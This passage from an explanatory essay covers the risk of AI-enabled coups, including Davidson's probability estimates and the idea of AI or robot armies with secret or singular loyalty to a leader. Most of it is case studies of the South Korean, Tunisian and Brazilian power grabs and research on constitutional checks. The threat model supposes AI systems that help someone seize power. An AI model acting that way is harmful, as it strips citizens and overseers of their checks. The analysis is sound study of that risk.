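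AI could also help citizens and rival institutions. Journalists could search procurement records for suspicious contracts, lawyers could prepare challenges faster, and opposition parties could get strategic advice as good as the government's. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting AI to a few trusted organizations would itself concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predicts far faster change than they do, also recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and across countries.

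Making AI widely available would do a lot to prevent exclusive access but much less to counter singular loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that opponents could not load their own software onto the government's robots, and their AI would have no legal authority to act within the government. If a president's robots surrounded the parliament, even a strong legal argument from the opposition's AI would help only if someone with enough force was willing to act on it.

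Opponents might also have too little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century in which events happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Courts and legislatures would not speed up to match. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, it would change as much during a two-year court case as it now does in twenty years, and the ruling might concern weapons that were already obsolete. AI could help a judge read the documents faster, but it could not bring forward an election date set by the constitution.

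### Leaders who already command an army

Some people may not need secret loyalties or hidden factories to seize power, because they already have most of the means to do it. The US president and the general secretary of China's Communist Party command huge armed forces and intelligence services. According to a rival view of the danger, sitting leaders like these could most easily gain unchecked power, mostly by ordinary means, and AI would mainly make their rule permanent.

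A president trying to seize power would have several advantages. Subordinates usually obey orders of unclear legality in an emergency, and the sudden arrival of very powerful AI could be one. The president would have good reasons to take control of a technology that threatened national security, so his first steps could be both lawful and popular. American courts often defer to the president on security, and by the time they rule against him the damage may be irreversible. He would also need very few people to help him actively, as long as most others did nothing.

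The leader's position would also attract anyone else who wanted power. An AI company that tried to build its own army would probably alert the government long before it was ready, so it would do better to win over or manipulate the president. Foreign conquerors have often worked through existing leaders too. After 1945, the American occupiers governed Japan through its emperor and existing bureaucracy, which people were used to obeying.

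A president who expects to face voters again, or to live under a successor with the same powers, has good reason not to abuse his own. Rapid change could weaken that reason if the next two years might decide who controls the most powerful technology ever built. He may also fear what a rival would do with it, and the people around him may share that fear.

The careers of Hitler, Stalin and Orbán support much of this view, and Davidson partly agrees. He thinks an openly loyal robot army is the simplest route to an AI-enabled coup, because a president can demand one publicly while a company has to hide its actions. He also sees a very large risk in China and Russia, where leaders have already completed at least the first half of the steps.

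The disagreement is mostly about how much AI would help before a takeover is complete. In the earlier table of invented cases, *p* was the yearly risk of a takeover and *q* the yearly chance of recovering from one. The rival view is that AI would mainly lower *q*, while Davidson and colleagues expect it to raise *p* as well. The answer affects which precautions are worthwhile, since checking AI for secret loyalties would not stop a president whose AI obeyed him openly.

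The rival view probably understates AI's effect on *p* in countries whose soldiers take the law seriously. Davidson notes that Donald Trump met friction from the military when he wanted its help to deter protests. If the fear of such refusals helps keep presidents within the law, replacing soldiers with obedient machines would make a takeover easier to start as well as to sustain. The rival view is more convincing for China, where the general secretary faces much weaker limits.

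### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

A government might also come to neglect its citizens without anyone planning a coup. Rulers have often shared power because they needed something from their citizens. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites extended the vote and finds that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. Industrialization also made educated workers more valuable and gave them more bargaining power. If AI did most of the fighting and work, elites would lose these reasons to share power.

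Oil states are a partial comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens and tends to become less accountable to them, which is part of what researchers call the resource curse. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxing AI companies. If a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work, a strike that halves this work for a year costs the government $40 billion. If AI companies supply $95 billion and people's work only $5 billion, the same strike costs $2.5 billion.

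Such a government would not necessarily leave its people poor. The Gulf monarchies provide services to their citizens partly to secure their own rule, and von Knebel thinks highly automated autocracies might do the same. These autocracies could be unusually stable, because they would have popular support without granting political rights.

The comparison with oil is weaker for established democracies. In a 2015 review of the evidence, the political scientist Michael Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from turning democracies into autocracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. However, von Knebel cites research finding that countries with oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarianism after trying democracy.

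It is also unclear whether wealth from AI would have the same political effects as wealth from oil. Under one theory that von Knebel discusses, rich people fear democracy less when they can move their money abroad, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. The owner of an oil well cannot move it, and so has more to fear from voters. AI companies own data centres, which are hard to move, but they also own software, which they can copy to another country in hours.

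The history behind the economic argument is uncertain too. Modern democracy is young, so there are few cases to compare, and war, industry and mass education spread during the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate. Most importantly, citizens of today's democracies already have the vote. They could use it to tax AI companies and share the proceeds before their work lost its value, a chance the subjects of an oil monarchy never had. If the economic argument is right, elites would have a motive to take the vote away, but they would still need a means of doing so.

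### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

In July 2025, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within thirty years. He put the risk from existing political trends without AI at perhaps 2%, roughly a fifth as high. If the risk were the same every year, these would be about 0.35% and 0.07% a year.

He repeated the 10% figure to AXRP the following month and called it "very made up". He thought some of the necessary conditions were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI and their leaders wanting more influence. He was less sure that one of these leaders would do something really egregious, or that the attempt would work. Giving each of these steps a 40% chance yields 16%, which he treated as roughly consistent with 10%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a president could each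 attempt a coup.

The result depends heavily on these guesses. If the two uncertain steps have a 20% chance each, it is 4%, and at 60% each, it is 36%. Davidson also made both original estimates within a month, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The estimate is best read as a sign that Davidson takes the risk seriously and thinks AI accounts for most of it.

He gave no figure for the next five years, but said he would see no real risk in that period without the possibility that AI will automate AI research and then improve very quickly. In the longer run, he expects the danger to peak and then fall, provided that the AI running armies and ministries has firm rules against helping anyone seize power. A country that automated its army without such rules could remain at risk as long as the machines obeyed whoever was in charge.

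## What stops a leader who tries to seize power?

Soldiers and officials can obstruct a president who tries to seize power, and replacing them with machines would remove that obstacle. Soldiers and officials behaved very differently across three recent attempts by sitting presidents to seize or keep power, none of which depended on AI. Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and lifted it six hours later. Kais Saied of Tunisia closed parliament in July 2021 and still rules. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the 2022 election and, according to Brazil's Supreme Court, plotted to stay in office, but he could not get the army to help.

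### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Yoon, a conservative, faced a parliament controlled by the opposition, which had filed 22 impeachment motions against his officials and was cutting his budget. The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law unfolded* (2025), based on the indictment and investigators' records, traces his plans to a secret meeting in March or April 2024, where he told security chiefs that emergency powers were the only way forward. He raised the subject at least seven times with Kim Yong-hyun, who became defence minister that September and drafted the martial law documents in late November.

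On the evening of 3 December, Yoon and Kim gave the heads of the national and Seoul police written orders to blockade the National Assembly. From 8 p.m. Yoon summoned his ministers, six of whom pleaded with him to stop. The eleventh minister arrived at 10:17, giving the Cabinet a quorum. Yoon announced his decision and left the room.

At 10:23 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of sympathizing with North Korea. A decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. But Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 lawmakers demand it. The opposition needed to get 151 lawmakers into the chamber to vote before soldiers could clear it.

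The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to parliament and asked citizens to come and help. Police were blocking the gates, so he climbed a fence, as did the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik. Woo had arrived by 11:14, according to the timeline *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The national police chief, whom Yoon phoned six times, ordered a complete blockade, and some lawmakers never got in.

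Special forces were coming by helicopter, but they needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* reports that he refused three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters arrived at about 11:40 by this account and around midnight by others. By midnight, more than 150 lawmakers had reached parliament.

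Soldiers then smashed windows to get into the main building. Staff blocked the doors with boxes, tables and chairs, and some sprayed the troops with fire extinguishers. Outside, people stood in front of army vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. In the chamber, members shouted at the Speaker to hurry, according to To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law*. He insisted on following procedure, which made the vote harder for Yoon to challenge. The session opened at 1:01 a.m., and two minutes later all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

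Soldiers began to leave within minutes, but Yoon waited until 4:29, almost three and a half hours after the vote, to announce that he would comply. Prosecutors later alleged that in the meantime he had told a commander that he could declare martial law again. His Cabinet formally ended martial law at about 4:30.

### Slow obedience

Few soldiers openly refused to take part that night. More of them carried out their orders slowly or incompletely.

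The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the army's special forces to break down the door and pull the lawmakers out before they had a quorum. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, had already sent troops to parliament, but he says in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) that he ignored the order to remove lawmakers. He judged it clearly illegal and expected that soldiers who carried it out would face trial.

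Troops also entered the National Election Commission, where Yoon wanted to look for evidence of electoral fraud. They took the duty officers' phones and photographed the servers but removed none. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) attributed this to the unit's passive resistance, and said a counterintelligence officer decided on the way that his orders were unlawful and turned back at a motorway rest stop. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that the defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. It links their conduct to the memory of Gwangju, where the army killed well over a hundred people under martial law in 1980.

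An officer who doesn't know which side will win is safer obeying orders slowly than mutinying. If martial law holds, he can blame his delay on traffic, and if it collapses, he can say he resisted. This makes his motives hard to establish afterwards.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became a national hero for telling his troops to wait at the Seogang Bridge instead of crossing to the island where parliament stands. In 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with playing an important part in the insurrection and argued, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, that he had not refused orders. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges* reports that the prosecutor's team says it has evidence Cho told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. If that is right, he may have been preparing to remove lawmakers without gunfire. No court has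 ruled on the charge, but whatever Cho intended, the troops were still at the bridge when they could have made a difference.

### Yoon's removal and trials

Yoon's party protected him at first. Impeachment required 200 votes and the opposition had 192 seats, so the first motion failed on 7 December when nearly all of his party's lawmakers stayed away. A week later 204 members voted for a second motion, including at least twelve from his party. The vote suspended him from office, but he resisted detention. In January 2025 his bodyguards blocked investigators who came to detain him, and the investigators succeeded only in a second, much larger operation.

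South Korea's Constitutional Court had only eight judges for its nine seats, and six had to agree to remove a president. Two of the judges were due to retire on 18 April, which would have left the court without a quorum. The court unanimously removed President Yoon on 4 April, 111 days after his impeachment. It had decided two earlier presidential impeachments in 63 and 91 days (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

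Yoon argued that he had meant martial law only as a warning and that it had done no harm because it ended so quickly. The judges replied that the law does not provide for martial law as a warning. They attributed parliament's quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces" (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Asia Business Daily). The quick end therefore did not excuse Yoon, because it depended on other people failing to carry out his orders.

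The criminal cases have taken longer. On 19 February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, after finding that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians. He has appealed, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal court's verdict.

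On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in a separate case, making it final. He was convicted of denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide this and later destroying it, and using the presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*).

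In November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a retrial of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and cleared him over his conduct before martial law was declared. But it held that he had joined the insurrection afterwards by pressing ministers to sign the decree and discussing how to cut off power and water to media outlets, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). The Cabinet was supposed to be the first check on a declaration of martial law, and several ministers objected that night, but Han, its most senior member, helped carry it out.

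### Tunis, 25 July 2021

Tunisia was the only country where the Arab uprisings of 2011 produced a lasting democracy. Saied, a former lecturer in constitutional law with no party of his own, won the presidency in 2019 with 73% of the run-off vote. By the summer of 2021, the economy was in crisis, Covid was killing Tunisians at one of the highest rates in the world, and lawmakers had assaulted a colleague in the chamber. On 25 July, crowds in several cities demanded that parliament be dissolved, and some attacked the offices of its largest party, the Islamist Ennahda.

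That evening Saied appeared on television beside army and police commanders. He suspended parliament for 30 days, dismissed the prime minister and lifted lawmakers' immunity from prosecution. He relied on Article 80 of the 2014 constitution, which allowed exceptional measures against an imminent danger but also required parliament to stay in session. Before dawn Rached Ghannouchi, the Speaker and leader of Ennahda, drove to parliament with several colleagues and found the gates locked and soldiers behind them. He waited outside in his car for hours and then left.

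Even if the lawmakers had got in, they would have had no equivalent of South Korea's Article 77. Under Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution, the Speaker or 30 members could ask the Constitutional Court after 30 days to decide whether the emergency still existed, but that court did not exist. The constitution required the state to set it up within a year of the 2014 elections, with parliament, the judges' council and the president each choosing four of its twelve members. Parliament's choices needed a two-thirds majority, and in more than six years the parties agreed on only one judge. When lawmakers voted in 2021 to lower the threshold, Saied refused to sign the bill because the deadline for setting up the court had passed long before.

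Most of the public supported Saied. Crowds celebrated in the streets that night, and a poll by the Tunisian firm Emrhod later that week found 87% support for his measures. People blamed parliament for the crisis, and Saied promised the suspension would be temporary. The UGTT, a trade union federation strong enough to shut down the economy, asked for guarantees but did not oppose him. Ennahda called its supporters into the streets, but few came, and it soon told them to go home.

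Tunisia's army had several reasons to obey the president's order. He was its lawful commander-in-chief, no court could declare the order illegal, and the public approved. The order was also easy to carry out, since soldiers only had to keep a gate shut and did not have to remove anyone from a building by force. The army had a tradition of staying out of politics, and officers may have thought obeying the president was neutral.

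Saied extended the suspension indefinitely in August and gave himself the power to rule by decree in September. On 30 March 2022 more than half of the 217 lawmakers met by video, and 116 of them voted to cancel his measures. He dissolved parliament the same day, and the authorities began investigating those who had taken part. He had already replaced the judges' council, and that June he dismissed 57 judges. The administrative court suspended most of these dismissals, but the government ignored the court. With turnout at about 30%, voters approved a new constitution that gave the president far more power.

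The courts have since convicted many of his opponents. In September 2026 Tunisia's highest court upheld sentences of up to 45 years for conspiracy against the state, according to the Associated Press's *Tunisia’s top court upholds opposition convictions in a state security case* (2026). The 34 defendants included opposition leaders, lawyers and businessmen, and allAfrica's *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures* (2026) reports that they cannot appeal again.

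### Brasília, October 2022 to January 2023

Bolsonaro, a former army captain, lost the presidential run-off of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 1.8 percentage points. He had spent more than a year claiming that the voting machines were unreliable. The speaker of the lower house, one of his allies, accepted the result that night, and foreign governments congratulated Lula within hours.

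On 22 November Bolsonaro's party asked the electoral court to throw out the run-off votes from more than half of the voting machines. The court asked the party to include the first round in its complaint, because that round had used the same machines and the party had won many seats in it. The party refused, and the next day the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, rejected the complaint and fined the party about 23 million reais (more than $4 million).

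The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 of leading a much wider plan. It found that his circle had used the intelligence agency against opponents and the highway police to obstruct voters in areas that favoured Lula. They had also drafted a decree to overturn the result, one version of which ordered Moraes's arrest. A general close to Bolsonaro had written a plan to kill Lula, the vice-president-elect and Moraes. The general admitted writing it but said he had shown it to nobody. The court's majority concluded that Bolsonaro knew of it.

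The plan needed the support of the armed forces. On 7 December 2022 Bolsonaro discussed a draft of the decree with the army and navy commanders, and a week later his defence minister presented a version to all three service chiefs. The navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his forces, according to the court that later sentenced him to 24 years in prison. The army's commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force's, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, refused, though Bolsonaro had appointed them both. Baptista Junior testified that he had asked whether the document would stop Lula from taking office, got no answer, and declined to accept a copy. He also said that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered warning Bolsonaro of the legal consequences but denied threatening to arrest him.

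Bolsonaro never signed the decree, and he flew to Florida two days before Lula took office. On 8 January 2023 thousands of his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, many of them hoping the army would step in. It didn't, and police had cleared the buildings by the evening.

The court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months by four votes to one. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, thought the court lacked jurisdiction and that discussing a coup fell short of attempting one. Bolsonaro's lawyers made a similar argument, and his supporters objected that Moraes, an intended victim, had overseen the case. The testimony of two commanders is harder to dismiss as the work of Bolsonaro's enemies, because he had chosen both men himself.

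Bolsonaro began serving his sentence in November 2025 and is now under house arrest. In May 2026 Congress enacted a law that changes how judges calculate sentences for two of his crimes and lets prisoners move to less strict conditions sooner (Martins, *Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026). On 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court, including Moraes, voted to uphold the law (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). The ruling does not automatically shorten any sentence (Mann, *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law*, 2026), and Moraes is expected to decide how much to reduce Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's son Flávio lost the 2026 presidential election to Lula, but Bolsonaro himself could be a contender in 2030 if the courts let him run.

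### How quickly the checks acted

The table counts time from the act that each check was responding to.

| Check | Did it resist? | How fast | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: parliament | Yes | 2 hours 40 minutes | Ended martial law, then impeached Yoon on day 11 |
| South Korea: army and police | Partly | The same night | Kept some lawmakers out but dragged none from the chamber |
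| South Korea: Constitutional Court | Yes | 111 days after impeachment | Removed Yoon, 8 to 0 |
| South Korea: criminal courts | Yes | 14 months | Life sentence, under appeal |
| Tunisia: parliament | Too late | 8 months | Voted to cancel Saied's measures, and he dissolved it |
| Tunisia: Constitutional Court | Did not exist | – | – |
| Tunisia: army | No | The same night | Kept lawmakers out |
| Tunisia: administrative court | Yes | About 2 months | Suspended most dismissals of judges, and the government ignored it |
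| Brazil: electoral court | Yes | 1 day | Rejected the challenge to the result |
| Brazil: service commanders | Two of three | At the meetings | Refused to support the decree |
| Brazil: Supreme Court | Yes | 2 years 9 months | Convicted Bolsonaro, 4 to 1 |

Constitutional and criminal courts took months or years to rule on the leaders themselves, so they could not have stopped any of these attempts in the first hours. The people who could stop them were already in the building, at the gate or in the chain of command. Parliament had already suspended Yoon, and voters had already removed Bolsonaro, when judges ruled against them. In Tunisia, by contrast, administrative judges ruled against a president who still commanded the police.

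But the prospect of a trial can affect what people do on the first night. Kwak says he thought about his soldiers' legal liability, and Freire Gomes says he raised Bolsonaro's. Leaders seem harder to deter. In 1996 South Korean courts convicted the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan of mutiny and treason and sentenced him to death. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and a presidential pardon freed him in 1997. Yoon, a former prosecutor, knew this history when he declared martial law.

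### Choices, rules and planning

Individual choices mattered most in Brazil. The army is by far the largest of the three services, so the navy could not have carried out the decree against its wishes, and Freire Gomes's refusal was close to a veto. Bolsonaro could legally have dismissed him and sought a more willing general. But a new commander would have had only a couple of weeks to persuade the other army officers, each of whom would have been guessing what the rest would do. Freire Gomes's refusal probably stopped that month's plan, though it could still have failed if he had agreed.

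In South Korea, the rules gave many people a lawful way to respond to martial law. Lawmakers did not have to debate whether to resist, because Article 77 set the number of votes needed to require the president to lift it. The vote also gave soldiers a public reason to leave, whatever they thought of Yoon. The colonel who delayed the helicopters was applying an ordinary airspace rule, which takes less courage than defying a president.

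Tunisian lawmakers had much weaker legal powers than South Korea's. The constitution required them to stay in session but gave them no vote to end the emergency, and the only court that could review it had no judges. Eventually 116 of them voted to cancel Saied's measures, a slightly larger share of parliament than South Korean law would have required. But their vote had no clear legal force, and by then soldiers had been obeying Saied for eight months.

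A better rule might not have saved Tunisia's parliament, because soldiers who ignored the instruction that it stay in session could have ignored a vote too. Saied was popular and the parliament was not, while Yoon's approval rating was about 20% before he declared martial law. South Korea had both the better rules and the unpopular president, so comparing these cases cannot show how much each factor mattered.

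The leaders also differed in how well they planned. Saied acted on a holiday, after a day of protests against parliament, and had soldiers at parliament's gates before the lawmakers arrived. Yoon acted on a Tuesday night, when many lawmakers were in Seoul, and left television, the internet and the phone network running. He boasted to his ministers that not even his wife knew of the plan. Secrecy prevents leaks, but it also meant that nobody had cleared the helicopters' route and some officers learned of their mission only when they had to carry it out.

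Bolsonaro consulted his commanders beforehand and learned that two of them would refuse, so he avoided a public failure like Yoon's. But consulting them also created witnesses, whose evidence helped convict him.

### Was South Korea lucky?

The political scientist John Delury wrote soon afterwards that democracy had survived in South Korea "thanks to courage and luck". Luck probably played a part. The first request for the helicopters to cross Seoul's airspace came at 10:46, almost half an hour before the Speaker reached parliament. Had Colonel Kim approved it at once, special forces might have been waiting in the chamber when the lawmakers arrived. The soldiers were armed, and one nervous shot at the doors could have started a massacre.

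On the other hand, the vote itself was not close. Even without the 18 members of Yoon's party, 172 lawmakers voted to end martial law, 21 more than necessary. A simple model suggests that the result depended less on whether any one lawmaker slipped on a fence or got stuck in traffic than on how tight the blockade was. If each of the opposition's 192 lawmakers independently had a 90% chance of getting in, about the share who did, the chance that at least 151 would make it was over 99.9%. If a tighter blockade had cut each one's chance to 75%, the chance of reaching 151 without help from Yoon's party would have fallen to about 14%.

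The outcome therefore depended heavily on the few decisions that affected every lawmaker at once, such as when the police sealed the gates and when the troops landed. Several of those decisions went parliament's way, and this was not only luck, because they had causes in common. Yoon had prepared badly, many officers knew what had happened at Gwangju, and probably few believed there was an emergency. People who shared these doubts were likely to hesitate at many points in the chain of command, so a different colonel might well have stalled too, while armed machines might not have.

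Even if the vote to lift martial law had failed, Yoon might not have held on to power. He would have faced falling markets, huge crowds and an army that had not agreed to rule the country. But investigators found that the defence minister had sought the locations of the Speaker and party leaders in order to arrest them, and those arrests would have made it harder for opponents to organize. South Korea was probably lucky that martial law ended within six hours and that nobody died. It is less likely that luck alone prevented a dictatorship, although we cannot tell from one night how often the same plan would have worked.

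## Do constitutions restrain leaders?

Tunisia's soldiers kept parliament shut although the constitution required it to stay in session. A constitution can't enforce itself, so a leader who controls the army can break it unless other people make that risky. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, hoped that rival officials would do so. The political scientist Barry Weingast later argued that citizens have to do it together.

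### Madison's rival offices

Madison distrusted written limits on power without a means of enforcement, which he called "parchment barriers". In *The Federalist No. 51* (February 1788), he proposed giving the people in each branch of government both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. The means include a president's veto and a legislature's power to refuse money. The motive is self-interest. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", because a senator who wants to be important will defend the Senate's powers. He also warned that judges or presidents whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only.

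Madison's plan works only if politicians care more about their office than their party. A member of Congress who belongs to the president's party may gain more from the president's success than from a stronger Congress, and may lose the next primary for resisting him. The plan also doesn't explain why soldiers and officials would side with a legislature that the president ignores.

### Weingast's two groups

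Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two groups, farmers and merchants, face a ruler who can seize the merchants' property. The merchants lose 3 if he does. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so, whether or not the resistance works. The ruler falls, and the merchants keep their property, only if both groups resist.

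| Who resists | Merchants' result | Farmers' result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3 | 0 |
| Merchants only | −4 | 0 |
| Farmers only | −3 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The farmers do better by staying home whatever the merchants do. The merchants can see this, so they submit and lose 3 rather than resist alone and lose 4. The ruler can then rob the farmers the same way next year.

The groups can escape this trap if they expect to need each other again. Suppose abandoning the merchants now would raise the farmers' own risk of being robbed later by *q*. The farmers lose 1 by helping but save 3*q* on average, so helping is worthwhile if *q* is above one-third. A ruler can raise that threshold by sharing the loot with the farmers. If he gives them 1.5, they lose 2.5 in total by helping, and they will do it only if *q* is above five-sixths. Leaders use this tactic when they reward their own voters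 while persecuting someone else's.

A constitution can help by defining which acts both groups should treat as violations. Suppose the ruler issues a decree under a vague clause, and each group independently has a 60% chance of judging it illegal and resisting. Both resist only 36% of the time. If the decree breaks a clear rule and each group's chance rises to 95%, both resist 90% of the time. Suppose also that the ruler gains 3 if the seizure succeeds, loses 5 if he falls, and falls only if both groups resist. On average, he gains about 0.1 by issuing the decree under the vague clause and loses about 4.2 by breaking the clear rule. Weingast calls limits self-enforcing when officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

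His example is England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings attacked the Whigs, one of the two main factions, while the other, the Tories, stood by or helped. James II then turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders of both factions invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights that followed listed acts that both factions would oppose in future, such as raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

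*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* draws on research to give three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. The constitution must set clear limits, benefit both ruler and citizens, and serve every politically important group. A ruler can benefit from limits because people are more willing to help him gain power if they can punish him for breaking his promises to them.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. They argue that a constitution lasts only if every group able to overthrow it has reason not to, including groups that would prefer an authoritarian government. If generals or landowners expect to lose everything under elected governments, a clearly written constitution will not stop them from staging a coup.

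### Rights with an organization behind them

If citizens have to coordinate, the rights that survive should be those that organized groups can defend. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this prediction in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), which examined six political rights and separated organizational rights, such as forming a union or a party, from individual ones, such as free speech. A trade union already has members, money and a reason to fight when a government attacks it, whereas people who value free speech may never have met and disagree about which restrictions are acceptable.

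Chilton and Versteeg's *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* adds freedom of religion to the organizational rights, which also include the rights to unionize and form parties. It reports that these constitutional rights are associated with better treatment in practice. Constitutional promises of free speech, free movement, education and healthcare, and bans on torture, are not. The pattern does not depend on democracy or independent courts, because even autocrats who want to look lawful find it awkward when a large organization exposes a violation.

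Chilton and Versteeg think constitutional rights are like speed bumps, which slow a government but cannot stop one determined to repress. They reject the comparison of a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast.

Organizations also protect themselves first. Germany's Catholic Centre Party in 1933 and Tunisia's main union federation in 2021 each let a ruler attack others, hoping he would spare it, much as the farmers abandon the merchants in Weingast's model.

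### How often presidents overstay

A limit on a president's terms is much easier to police than a right to free speech, because anyone can count the terms a president has served. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, collected all 234 cases since 2000, across 106 countries, in which a constitution required a president to leave office by a certain year, and followed them until August 2018. They counted concrete steps to evade the limit, such as proposing an amendment, as attempts, but not jokes or idle suggestions.

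The study found 60 attempts by presidents to stay in office past the end of their terms, about a quarter of the 234 cases. Some presidents had left office early, and among those who reached the end of their terms, a third tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was about half.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
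| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of the 60 simply ignored the constitution, whereas an older study found nine leaders who had done so before 2000. China illustrates the difference a clear rule makes. Its government routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of a third term as president, the legislature changed the text first, by 2,958 votes to two. This fits Weingast's argument that leaders avoid breaking a rule when everyone can see the violation. It also shows that a leader with enough power can change the rule and still appear to act legally.

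Courts rarely helped to enforce term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that stopped an attempt to evade them, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked a third term for the popular president Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop an attempt but failed. Courts assisted the president in 30% of the successful attempts. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed, through coalitions that could include parties, students, unions and clergy. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament buildings.

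An amendment process gives opponents time to organize and a specific proposal to oppose, which may explain why it failed more often than asking a friendly court. But presidents also choose a strategy they expect to work. All sixteen who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for just one more term failed. Asking for more power surely did not make success more likely. Presidents probably asked for as much as they thought they could get, so the stronger ones were more likely to seek abolition.

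### Emergency powers

Nine in ten constitutions allow the government extra powers in an emergency. These clauses are meant to keep the government's response to a crisis within the law, but they can also let a leader legally bypass parliament, as Hitler did through Hindenburg's decrees.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13%, unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding its powers during one, or extending it too long. Autocracies did so more often than democracies. In a 2021 version of the study, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that violations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

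They found that emergencies were more often unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This seems to count against constitutional checks, but each added requirement is also another rule that a government can break. If one country requires two approvals and another none, the same behaviour by their leaders can be unlawful in the first and lawful in the second. A count of violations therefore cannot show which country's leader has more freedom.

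The usual pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law raised the risk. Democracies may have had stricter rules to break, and their governments may have broken the law in a hurry to save lives, with no plan to keep the emergency powers.

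Constitutional rules seem to affect how often leaders declare states of emergency. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found more emergencies in countries whose constitutions have no emergency provisions. It also found some evidence that constitutional rules constrained even governments installed by coups.

*Autocratization by Decree* (2020) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An annual risk of 4%, for example, would rise to 7%. Wars, riots and economic collapse can damage a democracy without any decree, so emergency powers may account for only part of the increase.

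### The text or the country that wrote it?

All these studies have difficulty isolating a constitution's effect, because the conditions that lead a country to adopt a right can also lead its government to respect it. For example, a country with powerful unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution, and its government is more likely to respect those rights even without the constitutional text.

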